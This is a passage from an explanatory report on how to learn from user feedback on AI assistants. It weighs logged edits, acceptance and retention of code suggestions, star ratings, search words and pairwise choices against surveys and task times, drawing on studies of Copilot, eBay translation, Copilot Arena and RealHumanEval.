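In the pooled data, 200 of the 220 edits (91%) make the email shorter, so a model trained on them would learn to write short emails, even though just as many people wanted a warmer email as a shorter one. The developer can correct this by dividing each edit by the editing rate of the group it came from, which statisticians call inverse probability weighting. An edit from a frequent editor then counts as 1/0.20 = 5 and one from a rare editor as 1/0.02 = 50, so the two groups have the same total weight.

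The imbalance matters less when everyone wants the same thing. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), three clinicians answered the same patient messages. For more than half of the messages, all three included empathetic wording, and the same was true of symptom questions and practical information. A developer could learn preferences this common from frequent editors alone.

The weights give the right answer here only because the two groups like the draft equally, which the developer can't confirm from the log. If only 40 of the rare editors wanted a change and half of them edited, the log would still contain 20 of their edits, but the same weights would give those 40 people the influence of 400. The developer needs to know how often a dissatisfied person edits, which in the original example is 50% for the frequent editors and 5% for the rare ones. To find out, the developer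 has to ask a random sample of users, including those who didn't edit, whether they were satisfied.

Large weights also make the result less reliable. Each edit from a rare editor counts ten times as much as one from a frequent editor, so a single ungrounded or accidental edit has ten times the effect. The 20 rare editors who did edit may also differ from the 380 who wanted a change but left the draft alone. Weighting doesn't correct for any such difference, because it only adjusts for differences between the groups.

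This weighting fails completely for people who never edit. Suppose the company has another 1,000 users who never edit a draft, 400 of whom want more detail in the email. Their editing rate is zero, so the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and they have no edits to multiply anyway. The developer could merge them with the rare editors, making 20 edits from 2,000 people, and give each edit a weight of 100. The total would then match the number of people, but all the extra weight would go to warmer emails, and the preference for more detail would still be missing.

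The four Irvine clinicians whose drafts showed no change may be users of this kind. Edits reveal even less about the 163 clinicians in the emergency network who never used the scribe, because they have no drafts to edit. To learn what such people want, a company could show them two drafts and ask which is better, or study the notes they write themselves.

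## Studies that check user behaviour against surveys and other measures

Researchers can't tell from a log of acceptances or edits alone whether it measures anything users care about. They have to compare it with something outside the log, such as users' opinions or the time users took to finish a task. Opinions are the weaker check because someone who likes an assistant may both accept more of its suggestions and speak well of it, and the two measures will then agree even if the assistant saves no time.

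### Acceptance and how productive people feel

In early 2022, GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot, then a free preview. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched 2,047 of the replies to four weeks of logs. Users had rated their agreement with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each person's answers into one score and looked for the logged measure that best predicted it.

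Acceptance rate correlated most strongly with reported productivity, at 0.24. This is a weak correlation, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in the productivity scores. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, then for two users picked at random, the one with the higher acceptance rate will also report higher productivity about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that retention did worse. They counted a suggestion as mostly unchanged if the edit distance was less than a third of the suggestion's length.

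| Measure for each user | Correlation with reported productivity |
|---|---|
| Share of shown suggestions that the user accepted | 0.24 |
| Share of shown suggestions accepted and mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 0.22 |
| Share of shown suggestions accepted and fully unchanged after ten minutes | 0.17 |
| Share of accepted suggestions mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 0.04 |
| Share of accepted suggestions fully unchanged after ten minutes | 0.00 |

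The second and third measures equal the acceptance rate multiplied by a retention rate, so much of their correlation comes from acceptance. The last two rows isolate retention, which predicts almost nothing. A programmer who keeps everything they accept may be accepting only obvious lines. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough suggestion worth tinkering with can help more than a perfect one that saves a few keystrokes.

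After ten minutes, users had on average left 46% of their accepted suggestions untouched and 76% mostly unchanged, so they had lightly edited about 30%. The measure predicted users' opinions nearly as well as acceptance did when it counted these lightly edited suggestions as successes (0.22), but less well when it counted them as failures (0.17). The paper doesn't test whether this difference is statistically significant, but we would expect it if people often make small edits to suggestions they are glad to have.

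All of these correlations compare people who were using the same model, so they don't show whether a better model would raise the acceptance rate, which is usually what a developer wants to know. Some programmers accept far more than others, and enthusiasm for the tool could explain both their acceptances and their survey answers. Survey respondents also had a slightly higher acceptance rate than Copilot users as a whole, so the survey had some participation bias.

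Acceptance rates also varied with the time of the week. Users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during normal working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found that people accepted more at the times when they usually worked, whenever those were. This did not fit their initial ideas that people might be more relaxed at weekends or might be working on easier personal projects. A company that tested one model on weekdays and another over a weekend could see a difference of about two percentage points even if the models were identical. Randomised trials like Microsoft's avoid this problem because both groups use Copilot over the same days.

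Acceptance rate is a better predictor than retention of how productive people feel, but neither predicts it well. A company would learn much more about how its users feel by asking them. The study also doesn't show that acceptance predicts how much work people get done. Ziegler and colleagues mention an earlier trial with 25 participants in which people liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster. They recommend acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model but warn against optimising for it, because a company could raise it just by cutting each suggestion in half.

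### A survey during a Copilot trial

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* includes a survey from an internal trial of the new unified model in the summer of 2026. Microsoft sent it to about 200 of the most active users of inline suggestions, all of whom had the new model, and asked how the past week's suggestions compared with those of earlier weeks. Of the 25 who replied, 22 had noticed no difference, three thought the suggestions had improved and none thought they had got worse.

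In Microsoft's separate trial with ordinary VS Code users, logged dismissals appeared to fall by about a tenth, and the survey answers were consistent with this. Someone who saw 500 suggestions a week and dismissed 2.4% of them would dismiss 12. A reduction of a tenth would spare them about one dismissal a week, which hardly anyone would remember. Researchers can detect such a small change in logs because they can add up the behaviour of many people.

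But the survey is poor evidence that the new model was as good as the old one. If 11% of such users thought the suggestions were worse, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 25 said so. Everyone also knew they were in a trial and compared the suggestions with their memory of earlier ones. Microsoft didn't ask a control group the same question.

The written comments are more useful. Sixteen people described problems or improvements they wanted, and six of them complained that suggestions interfered with their work. Some said that suggestions took over the Tab or Enter key, appeared while they were typing, or were hard to dismiss. If a programmer presses Tab to indent a line and a suggestion goes in instead, the log will probably record an acceptance. Another person complained that Copilot put back text they had just deleted. A log might show the dismissal, but a developer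 reading the log could easily blame the quality of the code.

Neither the survey nor the logs could therefore replace the other. Twenty-five opinions were too few to measure a change of a few per cent, and the logs showed the number of dismissals but not what had annoyed people.

### Star ratings and search words at eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) covers the e-commerce trial at eBay in which a translation system failed to learn from shoppers' star ratings. It examines why the ratings failed and what the system could learn from shoppers' searches instead. The trial is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback, because shoppers rated translations from eBay's live service and also used them to find products.

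eBay was translating English product titles into Spanish. When a shopper moved the mouse over a title, the site showed the original and invited them to give the translation one to five stars. Three bilingual annotators later rated 1,000 of the same titles, and their average ratings had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The annotators barely agreed with one another either, so the titles were hard to rate for anyone. But when three more annotators judged whether the shoppers' ratings were reasonable, they tended to agree with the high ones and dispute the low ones. Shoppers had given one star to the title of a packet of bean seeds, for example, and the first annotators had given it an average of 4.66.

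Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that shoppers were sometimes rating the product, its picture or the whole purchase. A chat rating can mislead in the same way if a user presses thumbs-down because the answer was slow or contained bad news.

The searches contained more specific information. A shopper typed a few words in Spanish, eBay translated them into English to find matching products, and then translated the products' titles into Spanish. eBay logged the search and the title the shopper clicked. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. eBay correctly translated "candado" as "lock", but translated "lock" in the product's title as "cerradura", the word for a door lock. The shopper's search shows that the title should have used "candado".

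The researchers trained a translation model on both kinds of feedback in several ways. The table gives the BLEU score and an edit rate, which measures how many edits it would take to turn the model's output into a reference translation. Higher BLEU scores and lower edit rates are better.

| Training | BLEU | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.4 | 57.6 |
| Star ratings as the reward | 28.2 | 57.8 |
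| Randomised star ratings as the reward | 28.2 | 57.6 |
| All rated translations as targets | 34.5 | 48.0 |
| Only five-star translations as targets | 34.4 | 48.0 |
| Equally many rated translations, picked at random | 34.2 | 48.1 |
| All clicked translations as targets | 34.4 | 47.9 |
| Only clicked translations containing every search word | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Clicked translations, with a reward for each search word | 34.5 | 46.9 |

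When the researchers used the stars as a reward, the model learned no more from the real ratings than from random ones. It improved a great deal when they trained it to reproduce the rated translations, but a random selection worked about as well as the five-star ones, and using all of them worked slightly better. The model had not been trained on product titles, so training on almost any of their translations helped.

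Predicting the ratings didn't help either. The researchers trained a second model to estimate how many stars a translation would get, but its estimates had a correlation of only 0.12 with real ratings. Training the translation model to get higher estimates raised the estimates but did not improve the translations, because the second model rated translations with serious faults highly. Meta had a similar problem when it trained its assistant to get more predicted hearts.

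Using clicks to select translations brought little more than using stars. The model did about as well with all the clicked translations as with all the rated ones, and keeping only those that contained every search word made little difference. (The study has no comparison with translations that shoppers saw and didn't click, so clicks may contain some information that this test missed.) Only when the researchers rewarded individual words that matched the search did the model clearly gain from the feedback itself. The edit rate fell by a further point, and the share of search words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 63% to 68%. Before any training on titles, it had been 46%. (The paper's text gives a total gain of 12 percentage points, but its own results work out at 22.)

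Measuring the share of search words favours the model, since it had been rewarded for that share. Rewarding search words raised BLEU by only about 0.1, though the gain was statistically significant.

In this study, behaviour was a better signal than stated opinion. But the advantage came from the words the shoppers typed, so it is evidence for the value of counterfactual content, not of behaviour in general. A click, like an acceptance, concerns only the text on the screen, whereas "candado" supplies a better alternative, as "Friday" does in Sam's edited email. Search words even have an advantage over edits, because the shopper chose them before seeing the translation and so couldn't be influenced by it.

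They also cover very little of the text, whereas an edit covers whatever the user chooses to fix. A two-word search can't show whether the rest of a fifteen-word title is right, and Kreutzer and colleagues had to combine the reward with ordinary training to stop the model from producing only search words.

### Choosing between two completions in the editor

A shopper's search differs from a star rating in several ways at once. Copilot Arena, an extension for VS Code, collects a judgement more similar to the one chat companies already use, a choice between two answers, but collects it while people work. The extension shows two completions from different models, one above the other (Chi, Chen and colleagues, *Copilot Arena*, 2025). The programmer presses Tab to accept the upper one or Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, or ignores both and keeps typing.

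Each acceptance is therefore also a comparison between two models. The two choices take almost the same effort, which removes the bias that arises when deleting is easier than adding, and the order of the models is random. Copilot Arena also waits until both completions are ready, so a faster model doesn't win by appearing first. Whether a user is generous or strict matters little, because the same person judges both models at the same moment.

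Over three months, 1,642 people using Copilot Arena made 11,604 choices among ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. The median choice took seven seconds, which suggests that people usually looked at the code before accepting it. But Copilot Arena served over 4.5 million suggestions, or about 390 for every choice. Many of these suggestions may have disappeared before anyone read them, and people were less likely to choose either completion when they had to wait longer. The rankings therefore come from a small and probably unusual share of the moments when people were coding.

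Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the answers of two chatbots. The rank correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena's coding questions and 0.48 for all its questions. The correlation with three standard coding tests was between −0.15 and 0.10. Choices in the editor seem to agree with choices in chat much more than with test scores.

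However, a correlation based on at most ten models is very uncertain. By a rough calculation, a result of 0.62 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.9, so the chat ranking might predict the editor ranking very well or hardly at all.

Chi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the kind of work. Only 40% of the coding questions in Chatbot Arena include any code, and 2.6% ask the model to fill a gap in existing code, whereas Copilot Arena's models always receive the user's code and usually have to fill a gap in it. To see which features mattered, the researchers split their own data in several ways and counted how many of the models' win rates against each other changed by more than about 17 percentage points. Of the 90 win rates, 28 changed by that much between work on websites or servers and algorithm problems, compared with 16 between long and short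 files and 6 between Python and other languages.

That makes the mix of tasks a plausible cause, but a chat company could change the mix without changing the kind of feedback. If Chatbot Arena's visitors had brought the same unfinished files and voted on the same completions, they might have produced the same ranking. The study doesn't test this, so it can't separate the effect of accepting code for use from the effect of the different tasks.

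A model's place in the ranking may also have depended partly on how well it suited the researchers' workaround for filling gaps in code. Many chat models were bad at this task, so Chi and colleagues told them to repeat some of the surrounding code, then removed the repetition from the output. In tests, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56% to 73% and that of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, from 7% to 49%. In one reassuring check, DeepSeek Coder did about equally well against the other models with the workaround and with its built-in method for filling gaps.

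Users' choices in Copilot Arena are closer to real use than votes on a chat website, and they may produce a different ranking of models. But the researchers didn't measure whether the chosen code worked or saved time, so we can only conclude that the ranking is better for someone choosing a model for coding in an editor. As a next step, they propose tracking how long users keep the code.

### Acceptance, opinion and speed

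To find out whether acceptances or opinions predict performance, researchers need to time people doing the same tasks with different models. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, did this with 243 people, four fifths of them computer science students. Each person had 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some had an assistant that completed their code, some could ask a chatbot, and a control group had no help.

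The models are now several generations old, so the times are weak evidence about current assistants, but the study can still be used to compare the signals. The table covers the three kinds of model that the researchers tested in both code completion and chat. Acceptance rates come from completion alone, while the times combine the two. CodeLlama is a family of Meta models, tested here with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

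| Model | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 | Time per task compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

Acceptances and ratings ranked the models in the same order, with the larger CodeLlama last. But people worked much faster with the larger CodeLlama than with the smaller one. A company choosing between the two by either measure would have picked the smaller CodeLlama, which gave users no benefit.

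The participants' comments help explain the mismatch. Among those who commented on the larger CodeLlama's completions, 54% said it lacked context, compared with 32% for the smaller one and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of the larger model's suggestions were in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about ten seconds to answer, while the other two took about five. Participants seem to have disliked the irrelevant suggestions and the wait, but still to have got enough help from the useful suggestions to finish sooner.

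People also rated chatbots as more helpful than code completion, although they worked at similar speeds with both. A company that compared its own chatbot and code completion by asking users might wrongly conclude that the chatbot saved them more time.

Each version of each model was tested with only about 25 to 35 people. Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with no assistant (p = 0.04). The time saved with the larger CodeLlama was not significant (p = 0.12), though in a direct comparison its users were 23% faster than those with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%). The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could also be due to chance (p = 0.19). The mismatch between opinion and speed therefore depends heavily on one model and may not hold for others. None of the assistants significantly increased the number of tasks people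 completed.

Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code, word for word, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the task times. One reason may be that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted and then delete it. The suggestion then counts as accepted but not as retained, which better reflects that the code was no use. This is slim evidence, however, because with only three models, a measure unrelated to speed would put the slowest model last one time in three.

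Ziegler and colleagues found the opposite, with acceptance matching the outcome more closely than retention did, but their outcome was how productive people felt. In RealHumanEval, acceptance also went with people's opinions, and retention did better only on speed. On this reading, the two studies agree that acceptance is closer to a rating than it looks, because it shows whether people like a suggestion when they see it. A developer who wants to know whether the suggestion helped has to look at what happens to it afterwards. Retention is still not a safe substitute for timing people's work, because Ziegler and colleagues' users valued many suggestions that they later edited.
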